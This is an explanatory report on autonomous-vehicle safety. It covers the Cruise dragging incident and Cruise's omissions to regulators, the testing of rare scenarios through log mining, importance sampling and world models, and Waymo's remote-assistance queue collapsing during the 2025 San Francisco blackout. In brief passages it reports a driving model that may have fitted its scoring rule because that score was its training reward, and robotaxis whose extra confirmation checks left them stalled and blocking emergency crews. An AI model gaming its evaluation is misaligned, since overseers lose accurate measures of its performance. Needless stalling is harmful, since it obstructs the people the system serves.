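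Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed. In ISO 21448 terms, the poor tracking at close range was a functional insufficiency, and a person lying low in front of the car was a triggering condition. The car's second stop was partly luck, because it happened only after her body resisted the car's motion, the wheels turned unevenly, and the software treated the mismatch as a malfunction. Otherwise, the car might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

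Pulling over after a collision is safe only if nobody is under the car, and the software had no reliable way to check. The maneuver is sensible after a minor scrape, and San Francisco's firefighters had complained for months about cars that stayed in the way. Exponent acknowledged that an attentive human driver would have known there had been some impact and investigated before driving on.

Koopman argues that the car should have needed approval from remote staff before moving. Cruise's remote assistants, who were in Arizona, connected within about five seconds, when the car was already pulling over. According to notes from Cruise's internal review, one of them could "see and hear the bumps". Waiting for their decision would have blocked a lane for a little longer, a minor problem compared with the risk of driving over someone.

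### What Cruise told regulators

Separately, Cruise failed to disclose the dragging after its staff had learned of it. A contractor at the scene photographed a trail of blood that night. By 3:45 a.m. an engineer had described the dragging in an internal message, and senior staff discussed it at meetings at 6:00 and 6:45. More than 100 employees had this information before Cruise met with the mayor's office, NHTSA and the DMV later that morning.

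At those three meetings, Cruise's representatives planned to play a 45-second video that showed the dragging and to answer any questions. Connection problems probably kept officials from seeing the video clearly, and nobody from Cruise told them what they had missed. When the video played properly for the city's police, fire and transport agencies that afternoon, officials noticed the dragging and asked about it.

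Cruise sent the video to NHTSA the same day but did not give the DMV a copy until ten days later. Its first two written reports to NHTSA left out the dragging. Cruise showed journalists a clip that ended before the robotaxi hit the pedestrian, because its leaders were preoccupied with correcting early news stories that blamed the robotaxi and omitted the Nissan.

Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgment and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but said the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead them. The firm reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current or former employees and contractors. It did not interview the regulators, and it could not determine for certain which video the DMV had seen. Smith (2024), a legal scholar, pointed out that the firm's clients included both Cruise and General Motors and that the report did not cover General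 Motors' internal discussions. The finding on intent looks weaker still because Cruise admitted in November 2024, in an agreement with federal prosecutors, that it had submitted a false report to influence NHTSA's investigation.

### The end of Cruise's robotaxi service

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, effective immediately. It said that the car had increased the risk of further injury to the pedestrian by pulling over, and that Cruise's omission had hindered the DMV's oversight. Cruise could still test in California with a driver at the wheel. Within days, it paused driverless operations in every city.

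In early November, Cruise filed a software recall covering 950 vehicles because a car might try to pull over after a collision when it should stay where it was, particularly if a pedestrian was low on the ground in front of it. Cruise said the updated software would have kept the car stationary on 2 October. The update fixed the decision to move, but the recall notice did not address the car's failure to anticipate that the Nissan might throw someone into its lane.

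Vogt resigned, Cruise dismissed nine other executives, and in December it laid off 24% of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). Cruise had not restarted its driverless service when General Motors announced in December 2024 that it would stop funding the robotaxi business, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand the business.

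## 2022 to 2026: Finding and generating rare scenarios

Cruise learned from a real injury that its cars could pull over with a person underneath. Developers want to find such failures before anyone is hurt, but ordinary test driving includes too few rare events, so they search recordings of past driving for unusual moments and create others in simulation.

### Searching recorded drives

Fleets log what their sensors detect and how each car responds. Searching these logs for unusual events is called log mining. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a public dataset that Waymo assembled this way. It contains 4,021 driving segments of 20 seconds each, with images from eight cameras, the car's motion and a simple route instruction.

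Waymo applied rules to labels that software had already attached to the logs, such as the type and path of each object, to find scenes in categories such as construction, cut-ins and debris. The special vehicles category covers emergency vehicles that block the road or require the car to pull over. Waymo also used Gemini, Google's AI model, to look for particular unusual objects, and people reviewed the results.

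Waymo tried the search on 6,391,012 miles of recent logs. The automated stage kept 6,888 miles, or about 0.1%, and reviewers kept about 30% of those. The claim that the scenes occur with a frequency of less than 0.03% is based on these results. That figure covers all the categories together and is fairly high for rare events. A fleet that drives a million miles a week would cover about 320 miles of such scenes in that time. By contrast, an event that happens once in 100 million miles had only a 6% chance of appearing anywhere in the logs Waymo searched.

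Mining also misses events that the fleet recorded but labelled wrongly. A search for emergency vehicles behind the car will miss an ambulance that the perception software labelled as a delivery van. Mining is therefore least reliable for the events that the software identifies poorly. The public dataset also has no sound, so researchers cannot use it to test how a car responds to a siren from a street it cannot see.

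*RefAV* (Davidson, Ramanan and Peri, 2025) lets engineers search driving logs by description, for example for a vehicle turning left across the car's path in the rain. A language model converts the description into a short program built from basic functions such as "turning" and "accelerating", and the program checks the path of every tracked object. To test such systems, the researchers compiled 10,000 descriptions for 1,000 short logs. The language model they used for this sometimes reversed a relationship, so that a search for bicycles in front of a car found cars in front of bicycles. It also left out conditions, as when its program for bicycles riding against traffic found those heading towards the car but did not check which side of the road they were on.

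In a 2026 contest on this dataset, the system in Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), *AutoMine Solution for AV2 2026 Scenario Mining Challenge*, was the best at identifying the relevant moments. It runs each program on real logs, checks the results and repairs the code. Its balanced accuracy, which averages the share of relevant moments found and the share of irrelevant moments rejected, was 77%, compared with 50% for guessing.

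A search with 77% accuracy would still need a lot of human review to find very rare events. Suppose it finds 77% of the moments that show a police officer directing traffic and correctly rejects 77% of those that don't. If one moment in 10,000 shows such an officer, the search would return about 3,000 false results for every correct one.

### Scoring a response to a rare scene

A log shows what one driver did, but other responses are often just as good. For the Waymo dataset, a labeller marks when the unusual event first becomes visible, and software proposes up to 64 paths for the next five seconds. Trained raters choose three, at least one of them acceptable, and score each from 0 to 10. They deduct two points for danger, a late reaction or breaking the law, which includes improper behaviour around emergency vehicles. They deduct one point for needless braking or inefficiency.

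The driving model being tested then proposes its own path, which receives the same score as a rated path if the two are close enough. At 11 m/s or more, the proposed path must be within 1 metre sideways and 4 metres lengthways of the rated path after three seconds, and within 1.8 and 7.2 metres after five. Outside those limits, the score falls exponentially. For example, if the raters gave 10 to pulling right for an ambulance and the model's path is 1.2 metres too far left after three seconds, it exceeds the limit by 20% and scores 10 × 0.1^0.2, or 6.3. If it is within the limits after five seconds, it scores 10 there and averages about 8.2.

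No response scores below 4, even a right turn where all three rated paths turn left. Poutine, the best of the entries that Xu and colleagues discuss in detail, averaged 7.99. A model that scored 9 in four fifths of the scenes and 4 in the rest would average 8, so a model with a high average can still make many serious mistakes. Poutine's developers also used the score as the reward in training, so part of its lead may come from fitting the scoring rule.

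The scoring is "open-loop", meaning the model proposes a path but never drives it, and nothing in the recording responds to the proposed path. Xu and colleagues chose open-loop scoring because realistic sensor simulation was too expensive.

Open-loop scores can miss large differences in driving performance. In *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* (2026), Holtz, Hanselmann and colleagues reduced the spatial detail available to a planning network. Its average error against recorded paths barely changed, from 1.45 to 1.43 metres, but its success rate when driving in a simulator rose from 36% to 57%. They suspect that the version with more detail had memorised landmarks from its training routes.

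### Replaying a real event with changes

Engineers can rebuild a recorded event in a simulator and let the current software drive through it to see what its decisions lead to. They can then change speeds, positions and timing.

Suppose a log shows the fire engine from the earlier example, which appears from behind a building 40 metres from the taxi's path, travelling at 15 m/s, and arrives 2.7 seconds later. The taxi takes half a second to react. If the taxi is travelling at speed v and is D metres from the engine's path, it must brake at v²/(2(D − 0.5v)) to stop short of it. Nine versions of the event give these results:

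| Taxi's speed | Braking needed from 25 m away | From 15 m away | From 10 m away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s | 0.8 m/s² | 1.5 m/s² | 2.6 m/s² |
| 10 m/s | 2.5 m/s² | 5.0 m/s² | 10 m/s² |
| 14 m/s | 5.4 m/s² | 12 m/s² | 33 m/s² |

If the taxi can brake at no more than 7 m/s², it cannot stop in time in three of the nine. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) similarly sort versions of a cut-in by the braking they require. They discard the trivial and impossible versions and test the difficult ones most densely. They assume that a car that passes one test will probably pass very similar ones, and that the harder the test, the more similar the others must be.

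Some impossible versions of a fire engine scenario are worth keeping because starting the replay earlier can make them solvable. A taxi travelling at 14 m/s cannot stop in time if it is 15 metres away when the engine appears. If the replay starts four seconds earlier, with the siren already audible, the software has time to slow the taxi to 6 m/s, and it could then stop within 15 metres by braking gently. A useful replay of Cruise's collision with the fire engine would have to include that earlier period, since the car may not have acted on the siren before it saw the engine.

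Small changes in timing can also reverse the right decision. If the taxi is travelling at 10 m/s and is 10 metres from the engine's path, it cannot stop in time but can get across. A 5-metre taxi would clear a 3-metre-wide path after 1.8 seconds, 0.9 seconds before the engine arrives. If the engine had first appeared at 25 metres, it would have arrived after 1.7 seconds and hit the taxi. The original log would contain only a near miss. *Simulating the Unseen* (2025) proposes altering near misses in this way to produce crashes that could have happened.

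In the simplest replays, the other vehicles repeat their recorded movements whatever the taxi does. If the taxi brakes earlier than it did in the log, the car behind may drive through it. This flaw is serious in scenes with an emergency vehicle, where many drivers make room at once.

*SIREN-Bench* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives simulated drivers rules of behaviour instead of fixed paths. Depending on the settings, drivers change lanes to clear the way, or pull to the edge and wait until the emergency vehicle has passed. A driver with no room to move tries again later. The simulator has seven adjustable templates, including one in which an emergency vehicle runs a red light through crossing traffic.

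Seven learned systems were tested on predicting where vehicles would go over the next five seconds in scenarios with an emergency vehicle. On average, all seven were less accurate than assuming that every vehicle keeps its current speed and direction. That assumption gave a mean error of 1.44 metres, compared with 1.88 for the best learned system. The learned systems did worst when the emergency vehicle crossed a stop-sign intersection through other traffic, with an average error of 4.82 metres. The systems had trained on other data, and each scenario template supplied only one episode, so the results are weak evidence about any commercial robotaxi. But they suggest that skill at predicting ordinary traffic may not carry over to traffic around an emergency vehicle.

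### Sampling danger more often

Varying one event shows how a car can fail but not how often it will. For that, testers can use importance sampling, which makes dangerous events more common in the simulator and then corrects for having done so. The estimated probability of a crash, P(A), is

P(A) ≈ (1/n) × the sum of W(x) × I(x) over n simulated runs, where W(x) = P(x)/q(x).

Here x is everything that happens in the traffic during one run, P(x) is its probability on real roads, and q(x) is its probability in the simulator. I(x) is 1 if the run ends in a crash and 0 if not. A situation the tester makes 1,000 times more common therefore counts for a thousandth as much.

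Suppose a fire engine comes down the oncoming lane at one intersection in 10,000, and the taxi crashes in 5% of those encounters. The crash rate from this cause is one in 200,000 intersections, so a tester would need about 5 million ordinary runs to see 25 crashes. If the tester puts the fire engine in half of the runs, 1,000 runs produce 25 crashes. The tester then weights each crash by the fire engine's real frequency divided by its frequency in the test, which is 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. The estimated crash rate is 25 × 0.0002/1,000, or one in 200,000, the same rate with 5,000 times fewer runs.

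Each of the 500 runs without a fire engine has a weight of about 2, so a single crash among them would raise the estimate about 400-fold. If none of them crash, the 3/n rule shows only that the crash rate in ordinary traffic is probably below 0.6%. The reduction in runs therefore depends on already knowing which runs are safe to neglect, which is a strong assumption for learned software. Liu and colleagues cite a finding that more than 90% of autonomous vehicle crashes happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand.

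Engineers cannot list the dangerous moments in dense traffic by hand, because these depend on the relative movements of many vehicles. *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, published in *Nature* in 2023 by Feng, Sun and colleagues, describes a method that learns to find them. A neural network controls the simulated vehicles around the car under test. It learns by reinforcement, trying actions and receiving rewards that depend on the results. This normally fails when crashes are very rare, because the network learns nothing from almost all of the simulation's steps. Feng and colleagues removed the steps with no danger of an imminent crash and joined the rest together. In one training task, this discarded 99.3% of the steps, and the network learned where the standard method had made no progress.

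In the resulting test, the surrounding vehicles drive normally most of the time, but at selected moments one of them makes a hostile move with a learned probability. The weight is the ratio of the move's natural probability to its learned probability.

The basic experiment used a 400-metre drive on a two-lane highway. The car crashed in about one run in 6 million in natural traffic and one in 310 in hostile traffic. After weighting, the rates, types and severity of crashes agreed within the precision of the test. Estimating the crash rate to within 30% took 190 million runs in natural traffic and about 91,000 in hostile traffic, roughly 2,100 times fewer.

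Crashes were about 20,000 times more common in the hostile traffic, but the speed-up was only about a tenth of that increase. The crashes are weighted unequally, so reaching the same precision takes more of them, in this case about 290 instead of 30.

In Feng and colleagues' simulation of a German roundabout, the number of runs fell from 8.9 million to 3,760. They also drove a real Lincoln, surrounded by virtual vehicles, on a highway track and an urban track. Overall, they report that testing was 1,000 to 100,000 times faster.

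This makes it much easier to estimate how often a car crashes in the kind of traffic that the simulator reproduces. Extending it to fire engines would require the probability that a fire engine uses the oncoming lane and a realistic model of how other drivers respond.

Later work has focused on making simulated crashes more realistic. Liu and colleagues let simulated drivers briefly overlook a nearby vehicle, so that crashes happen without being scripted. The researchers adjust the rate of each human error until the mix of crashes resembles real statistics. An earlier version of the framework, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), reports realistic crash rates and types in its simulated traffic. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) retrieves real crashes that resemble the current scene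 and uses them to guide the simulated road users.

A simulator that matches crash statistics may still be unrealistic about blocked ambulances, because those statistics leave them out. The formula would work just as well if A meant delaying an emergency crew by more than ten seconds, but testers would first have to define that event and find out how often the situations that lead to it arise.

### Generating scenes that nobody recorded

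Many traffic simulators move simplified objects around a map. To test perception as well, a simulator has to produce the data that the car's sensors would record. It can reconstruct a scene from a log of a real drive, but the images get worse when the simulated car drives too far from the original route, because the cameras never recorded what is there.

The missing views can be generated by a world model, a neural network trained on large amounts of video to produce the next images of a scene based on earlier events and the car's actions. In February, Waymo (2026) announced one based on Genie 3, a general world model from Google DeepMind. Waymo trained it further to produce lidar data as well as camera images. Engineers can change the car's route, rearrange the road layout and other road users, or describe a new scene in words. Waymo's examples include a tornado, a flooded cul-de-sac, an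 elephant and a broken-down truck facing the wrong way. The model can also convert an ordinary dashcam video into the camera and lidar data that a Waymo car would have recorded.

In the fire engine case, engineers could start from the real log, send the taxi down a side street it never entered, and have the model generate the view. They could also change the scene to night or add fog.

*NVIDIA OmniDreams* describes a similar system that works in a closed loop. The driving model chooses an action, the simulator moves the car, and the world model generates the next camera frames. According to NVIDIA, generated pedestrians, unlike recorded ones, can change their behaviour as the car approaches.

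The demonstrations show that these models can follow instructions and produce varied, convincing scenes, but not that a car would behave the same way in the real scene. The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* noted that Waymo's announcement included no benchmark results or independent evaluation. A basic check would be to regenerate real drives that the model had not trained on and compare the software's decisions in both versions. Even a good result would be only indirect evidence about a tornado, because there may be no real drive to compare.

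Generated images that look realistic to a person can still mislead a self-driving car. If the generated lidar data makes smoke too thin, the simulated taxi may drive past a fire where a real one would stop. Waymo's announcement describes camera and lidar output but not sound, so the model as described could not be used to test whether a taxi slows for a siren when the emergency vehicle is out of sight.

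World models also supply no reliable frequencies. An engineer can generate 1,000 wrong-way fire engines, but P(x) must still come from real roads.

### Driving models that reason in language

Developers will never test every unusual scene, so some are trying to build cars that can work out what to do in a new one. A vision-language-action model takes camera images, produces a description or chain of reasoning in words, and plans a path. Developers hope the model's general knowledge will help where driving examples are lacking. A model trained on text about fire hoses might avoid driving over one even if its driving data contained none.

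Poutine, which reasons in words before choosing a path, had the highest score among the entries Xu and colleagues compared. But two other reasoning models scored 7.74 and 7.56, below a model of a different type at 7.78, so reasoning alone does not explain Poutine's lead. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning improved the quality of its model's reasoning by 45%, as judged by another AI model, and the consistency between its reasoning and actions by 37%.

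*AnchorReasoning* (2026) adds training labels to Waymo's long-tail clips. The labels identify the objects that matter for the driving decision and explain how they should affect it.

A model that explains a driving scene well may still drive badly. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) tested 13 models on cause and effect in real driving scenes, including what would have happened if something had been different. The best model answered 70.6% of the questions correctly, and four did worse than random guessing. Across the models, language quality was not statistically linked to driving quality. When told to assume a change in the scene, most models either overreacted or kept to their original path. A taxi whose model keeps to its original path might describe an officer waving it back and still drive forward.

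Verbal instructions can also be too imprecise for the manoeuvre. *Judge, Then Drive* (2026) describes a system that evaluates a planned path and suggests corrections such as "adjust direction to the left". At construction sites, where the car may need to move over by half a metre, such an instruction could make the car overcorrect and hit cones or barriers. In *SteerVLA* (2026), a small general-purpose model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, could roughly describe a construction site but struggled to choose the car's immediate action, while a model trained on driving decisions chose a way around the site.

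Few tests have included emergency vehicles, and their results are poor. The base model in *Judge, Then Drive* yielded successfully in 20% of simulated encounters. It had only a front camera and could not see emergency vehicles coming from behind, so the paper attributes even those successes to chance.

Zhu and colleagues showed five vision-language models 105 simulated videos of encounters with emergency vehicles and asked whether each was normal, a near miss or a collision. The most accurate model scored 70% but identified no near misses or collisions. Answering "normal" every time would give the same score, because 70% of the videos were normal. Only one model identified any collisions, and it identified no near misses. All five models were fairly small, with 8 to 12 billion parameters. Larger ones may do better, but a car needs an answer within a fraction of a second, which limits the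 size of the model it can use.

### What a simulator leaves out

The main objection to all simulated testing is that a simulator omits whatever its makers do not know about. Scenario catalogues have the same weakness, and importance sampling does not remove it. The taxi in the earlier example crashes once in 200,000 intersections. Suppose that at one in 10,000 other intersections, an officer waves it backwards, and it crashes in 5% of those cases too. The true crash rate then doubles to one in 100,000. If the simulator contains no such officers, the estimate stays at one in 200,000 however many runs the tester adds.

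Learned generation partly solves this problem. A world model can draw on videos of places and events that no engineer at the company has encountered, and simulated drivers who make mistakes can produce crashes that nobody planned. *TeraSim* (2025) uses such simulated traffic to search for unknown unsafe events. But video collections have gaps too, and probably contain few street fires filmed from a car that is in the way. An engineer may also have to think of an event before asking the model to generate it.

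The test must then detect the failure. If a generated scene includes a fire hose and the taxi stops on it, a test that counts only collisions will pass the taxi.

Closed-course trials meet the objection differently, because real equipment has properties that nobody needs to program. Sirens echo on a test street, and hoses shift under a wheel. Researchers filmed a parked car and discovered how flashing emergency lights disrupt object detectors. A simulator would have shown the effect only if its makers had known to include it or its training data had happened to contain it.

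A trial like the 2017 one in Chandler is slow, however, and includes only what its organisers bring. Adding virtual traffic, as Feng and colleagues did, makes each hour on the track more productive, but the car's sensors cannot detect the virtual vehicles.

Engineers can check the simulator against track tests. They can stage 50 encounters on a track, reproduce them in the simulator, and compare when the taxi detects the siren, how hard it brakes and where it stops. Any differences would show where the simulator needs work before engineers rely on a million simulated encounters. Matching results would support using it for similar streets and vehicles, but not for a smoke-filled street if the track tests included no smoke.

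## December 2025: The San Francisco blackout and the limits of human help

When a driverless car meets a situation its developers never simulated, it can still send a request for help to a person. Every US company with driverless vehicles employs remote staff to answer these requests, and roadside crews, police and firefighters step in when an answer is not enough. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic signals around hundreds of Waymo's cars, which sent requests faster than the company's staff could handle them.

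### What remote assistants can do

In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how their remote staff work. Aurora (2026) replied that its staff can only advise its driverless trucks, not drive them, and Waymo's letter describes the same limit for its robotaxis. A Waymo car may request help even when it could confidently proceed. Software passes the request to an available assistant certified for that kind of question. Some questions are simple, such as whether the cabin is clean, while others require the assistant to suggest a path around an obstacle.

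Waymo's assistants do not watch the cars between requests. Waymo says its assistants take seconds to answer on average, and that its cars resolve the vast majority of requests themselves before an assistant replies. At Zoox, another robotaxi company, the assistant's software shows what the car's sensors detect, including sound, and the car's planned next move.

The car keeps control and can reject a remote assistant's suggestion. Waymo gives the example of a car that waited to follow a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it. But this safeguard has failed at least once. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites an NTSB finding that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from an assistant. A car that asks a question because it cannot determine the answer itself is much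 less able to reject a wrong answer than to reject a path where it detects a cyclist.

Advice also has little effect if the software cannot find a path it rates as safe. Waymo has a tool that lets specially trained staff move a stopped car at 2 mph from a lane of a fast road onto the shoulder, but by February it had used the tool only in training. Tesla lets its staff drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph as a last resort, so nobody has to wait for a first responder or an employee to move it. That could clear a blocked ambulance route quickly, but it requires a good connection, and the remote driver sees the street with a slight delay.

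### Seventy assistants for 3,000 cars

According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 assistants were on duty worldwide at any given time in February for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars. About half work in the Philippines and the rest in the United States. The 70 include a US-based event response team, which deals with collisions and talks to emergency crews, so fewer than 70 people were available for routine questions.

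Whether 70 assistants are enough depends on how often the cars need help and how long each answer takes. All seven companies refused to tell the senator's office how often their staff help. Waymo's cars drive more than 4 million miles a week, or about 400 miles a minute. If, hypothetically, they needed an answer once every 20 miles and each answer took 30 seconds, ten assistants would be busy on average, and 70 would be plenty on an ordinary day.

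Waymo plans its staffing using records of requests by city and time of day, and the mileage it expects. Those records can show that Saturday evenings are busy, but they contain few citywide blackouts.

### Guides, hotlines and training

Companies also need to give police and fire crews a way to deal with a car that has stopped in front of them. Waymo wrote a guide for first responders in 2018, before it launched its robotaxi service. By the time of an outside review in 2024, the company had trained more than 15,000 people from over 75 agencies. By December 2025 the total had passed 25,000, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025).

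These totals count people who received training and do not measure how well it works at a scene. Officers may also need to learn several sets of instructions. Police officials in four cities told the Police Executive Research Forum (PERF) that companies have different vehicles and operating procedures.

When a Waymo car blocks a crew, firefighters can call a hotline to have a remote operator move it. Patrick Rabbitt, a deputy chief of the San Francisco Fire Department, said that crews cannot always get through and that the operator sometimes cannot move the car, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). Waymo can then send its roadside staff or a tow truck, but firefighters who cannot wait have to move the car themselves.

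Even a call that gets through can take too long. OECD's *Waymo Robotaxi Blocks Emergency Crews During Deadly Dallas Explosion* (2026), an AI-generated summary in an incident database, describes a Waymo car that blocked crews for more than three minutes at a fatal gas explosion. A remote worker delayed the response by asking for an officer's identification. Such a check helps prevent strangers from having a car moved, but a company could do most of it beforehand, for example by giving each dispatch centre a code.

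In the 2024 review, TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company, found Waymo's first-responder programme consistent with industry guidelines. TÜV SÜD also took part in closed-course tests, which confirmed that the cars could recognise officers' instructions and handle active accident scenes, two abilities San Francisco's firefighters had asked for in 2023. But in its announcement, Waymo does not mention any test of how the hotline performs when many people call at once, or of what happens when hundreds of cars need help together.

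TÜV SÜD separately audited Waymo's remote assistance in 2025. It spent several days at an assistance centre, examined the training, and checked that staff advise the cars rather than drive them. Waymo does not mention a surge in demand in its description of this audit either, so a company can pass both reviews and still have too few staff to handle a blackout.

### The evening of 20 December

The power cut began with a fire at a PG&E substation and spread to about a third of San Francisco. Waymo had about 1,000 robotaxis in the city, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

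Waymo's cars were designed to treat dark signals as four-way stops, as human drivers in California must. But a car would sometimes request confirmation from a human assistant before crossing. Waymo had introduced this check "out of an abundance of caution" when its fleet was small, and said it had worked in smaller outages.

Such a check makes sense because a signal that appears dark may have lost power, or the camera may have missed its light. Police officers were also directing traffic at some intersections that evening, and their signals override the four-way-stop rule.

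Waymo's Chinmay Jain told a Board of Supervisors hearing on 2 March 2026 that the cars at first crossed most dark intersections without trouble. As the outage continued into the evening, more cars sent requests for confirmation, and responses took longer. Some cars waited in intersections, adding to the traffic jam. The Voice of San Francisco also reported that Waymo said it kept the service running because PG&E's estimates of when power would return had been too optimistic and because it wanted passengers already on their way to reach their destinations.

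Waymo eventually suspended the service, had its cars pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in waves. Meanwhile, city dispatchers had called Waymo's first-responder hotline 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. Mayor Daniel Lurie had to contact the company's executives personally.

SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, said that at least three Waymo cars directly hindered emergency services. They delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout.

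### How many cars stopped

The size of the failure did not become public for months. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* reported in January 2026 that Waymo was withholding the number of stalled cars. A judge at the California Public Utilities Commission had asked for the number and length of the stoppages, according to Waymo's response. The Voice of San Francisco reported that the judge reprimanded Waymo for treating the number as a trade secret.

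At the March hearing, a supervisor read out company data showing 1,593 stoppages in the affected area. Each lasted at least two minutes, according to *SF leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during Dec. power outage* (Wang, 2026).

| Figure | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1,593 | Stoppages in the outage area | The Voice of San Francisco |
| Just over 800 | Waymo cars that entered the outage area between noon and 11 p.m. | The Voice of San Francisco |
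| More than 7,000 | Dark signals that Waymo cars crossed successfully | Waymo |
| 62 | Cars retrieved by Waymo's roadside staff or tow trucks | KQED |
| 2 | Cars moved by first responders, by Waymo's count | KQED |
| At least 63 | Cars retrieved by hand, including at least two by first responders | SFCTA |

Some robotaxis must have stopped more than once, because there were more than 1,500 long stops and only about 800 cars entered the area, an average of about two stops per car. KQED and SFCTA both incorrectly described the stops as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, when the whole city had only about 1,000.

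The 7,000 successful crossings amount to only four or five for every long stop. A car that waited several minutes and then crossed may also appear in both counts.

The counts also explain only part of what happened. The 7,000 crossings would average about 11 a minute if spread evenly over the 11 hours from noon to 11 p.m. If every crossing had required a 30-second answer, five or six assistants could have kept up. The requests probably bunched in the evening, took much longer to answer than usual, or required assistants with a particular certificate. Cars may also have sent several requests from the same intersection. Waymo has released too little information to determine which of these happened, and at the hearing it declined to say how long its cars had obstructed traffic.

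### How one rare event fills a queue

Suppose a company's staff can clear 100 requests a minute and its cars normally send about 50. If the cars run into trouble independently, the number of requests each minute will usually be within about 14 (twice the square root of 50) of that average. It would almost never exceed 100 by chance, so the company appears to have twice the capacity it needs.

A blackout removes that independence because every car in the area meets the same problem. Suppose requests rise to 150 a minute. The queue then grows by 50 a minute, and after ten minutes 500 requests are waiting. A car that joins the queue at that point waits five minutes for an answer, perhaps in the middle of an intersection.

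The queue also lasts longer than the surge. If requests then fall to 75 a minute, the staff can reduce the queue by only 25 a minute, so clearing it takes another 20 minutes. During that time, a request from a stalled car in front of a fire engine may still be unanswered, even as conditions improve across the city.

In a real fleet, the queue cannot grow without limit, because a waiting car does not reach new intersections. Suppose 600 cars each need help once every four minutes of driving, which again produces 150 requests a minute at first. The queue levels off when 200 cars are waiting and 400 are moving, because 400 moving cars send the 100 requests a minute that the staff can clear. Each car then alternates between four minutes of driving and two minutes of waiting, so a third of the fleet is stationary at any moment. Stalled cars may make this worse by blocking others, which then also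 ask for help.

Small changes near the limit can have large effects. If the software improved and each car needed help every six minutes instead of every four, the 600 cars would send 100 requests a minute and the staff could just keep up. Increasing the staff by half would also let them keep up. A company can also take cars off the road before the queue builds. Zoox told Senator Markey that it monitors how busy its assistants are and will reduce the number of available robotaxis if necessary.

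A car that waits a long time for human help does less harm at the kerb than in an intersection. It could therefore pull over when an answer is late, as long as it looks for a space before it enters the intersection. It may not find one in heavy traffic.

The hotline was meant to be the backup when remote assistance failed, but it failed at the same time. Waymo blamed the delays on both on the surge in requests. Multiplying their ordinary failure rates doesn't give the chance that both will fail during a blackout, because the event that stops the cars also fills the hotline. If one stoppage in 100 leads a dispatcher to call, and one call in 100 fails on an ordinary day, multiplying the two gives one double failure in 10,000 stoppages, which is far too low for a blackout.

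A per-mile average doesn't show this clustering either. A blackout may happen once in tens of millions of fleet miles, but a fire department needs enough crews for the evening when hundreds of cars stop at once.

### When police and firefighters move the cars

Waymo counted only two cars that first responders moved during the blackout. Futurism reported that Mary Ellen Carroll, director of the city's Department of Emergency Management, testified that police had to help at four or more intersections by calling Waymo, calling a tow truck or moving the cars themselves. Both accounts can be correct, since an officer may spend half an hour dealing with a car without moving it.

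Carroll said the city had become "a default roadside assistance for these vehicles". Waymo agreed at the hearing that cities were relying too much on first responders to remove its cars.

The problem also occurred outside blackouts. In 2026, TechCrunch counted cases in which police or firefighters had to take over, and the trade publication School Bus Fleet put the number at six or more. One case began on 30 August 2025, when a burning car started a grass fire beside Interstate 280 south of San Francisco. The fire jumped the highway and closed it in both directions.

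California Highway Patrol officers turned the stranded southbound traffic around and escorted it the wrong way along the highway, back to an exit. The Almanac reported that a Waymo robotaxi was among the stranded vehicles and that an officer had to take it over. Driving the wrong way on a highway is normally very dangerous, so an ADS needs very strong evidence before it accepts such an instruction. Human drivers could understand the officers' plan from the smoke, the closed road and the cars turning around ahead.

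Six cases are few for a company that was on pace for more than 14 million rides in 2025, according to Fortune (2025), but the count is a minimum. It also doesn't measure the burden on emergency services, since an officer who moves a robotaxi at a fire has to leave other work. A company that records only that an officer successfully moved the car would miss the car's failure to handle the situation itself.

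### What Waymo changed and what the city wanted

Within days of the blackout, Waymo announced software that gives its cars information about regional power cuts so that they can cross dark intersections more decisively. This reduces the number of requests, which caused the queue, but it also weakens a check the company had added for safety. To judge the trade-off, an outsider would need to know how often assistants had corrected a car's choice at a dark signal and how many delays the check had caused.

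By March, Waymo had also revised its procedures for power cuts, given its hotline staff more training and created a system for deciding which problems to handle first. It said it could bring in more people during major incidents but would not say how many it had hired or when the extra capacity would be ready.

Supervisor Bilal Mahmood objected to relying on assistants in the Philippines during a local emergency. Jain replied that their location had made no difference, which is convincing on connection speed. A message typically takes 250 milliseconds to travel one way between a car and an assistant abroad, compared with 150 milliseconds for an assistant in the United States. That difference cannot explain a wait of several minutes. Senator Markey's office raised the stronger objection that overseas staff need a local driving licence but not a US one. They may know less about American roads,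 although there is no evidence that this caused the December delays.

The fire and emergency departments wanted their "avoid the area" notices to go directly into Waymo's software. One message could then redirect many cars, whereas a dispatcher on the hotline has to deal with them by talking to someone. Waymo's Sam Cooper would not commit to this change at the hearing. Mahmood contrasted the 53-minute hold with the 30 seconds that state law would allow from July.

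Supervisor Myrna Melgar told KQED that Waymo's support system was adequate for daily operations but not for disasters. An earthquake could be harder to manage than the December blackout because it might destroy the mobile network as well as the traffic signals. Axios reported that the blackout had disrupted mobile service, and Smith pointed out that without any wireless communication the cars could not have received remote help. Waymo says a car that loses its connection can continue safely until it finds a place to pull over. This plan is reasonable for one car, but several hundred cars in gridlock might not find enough kerb space.

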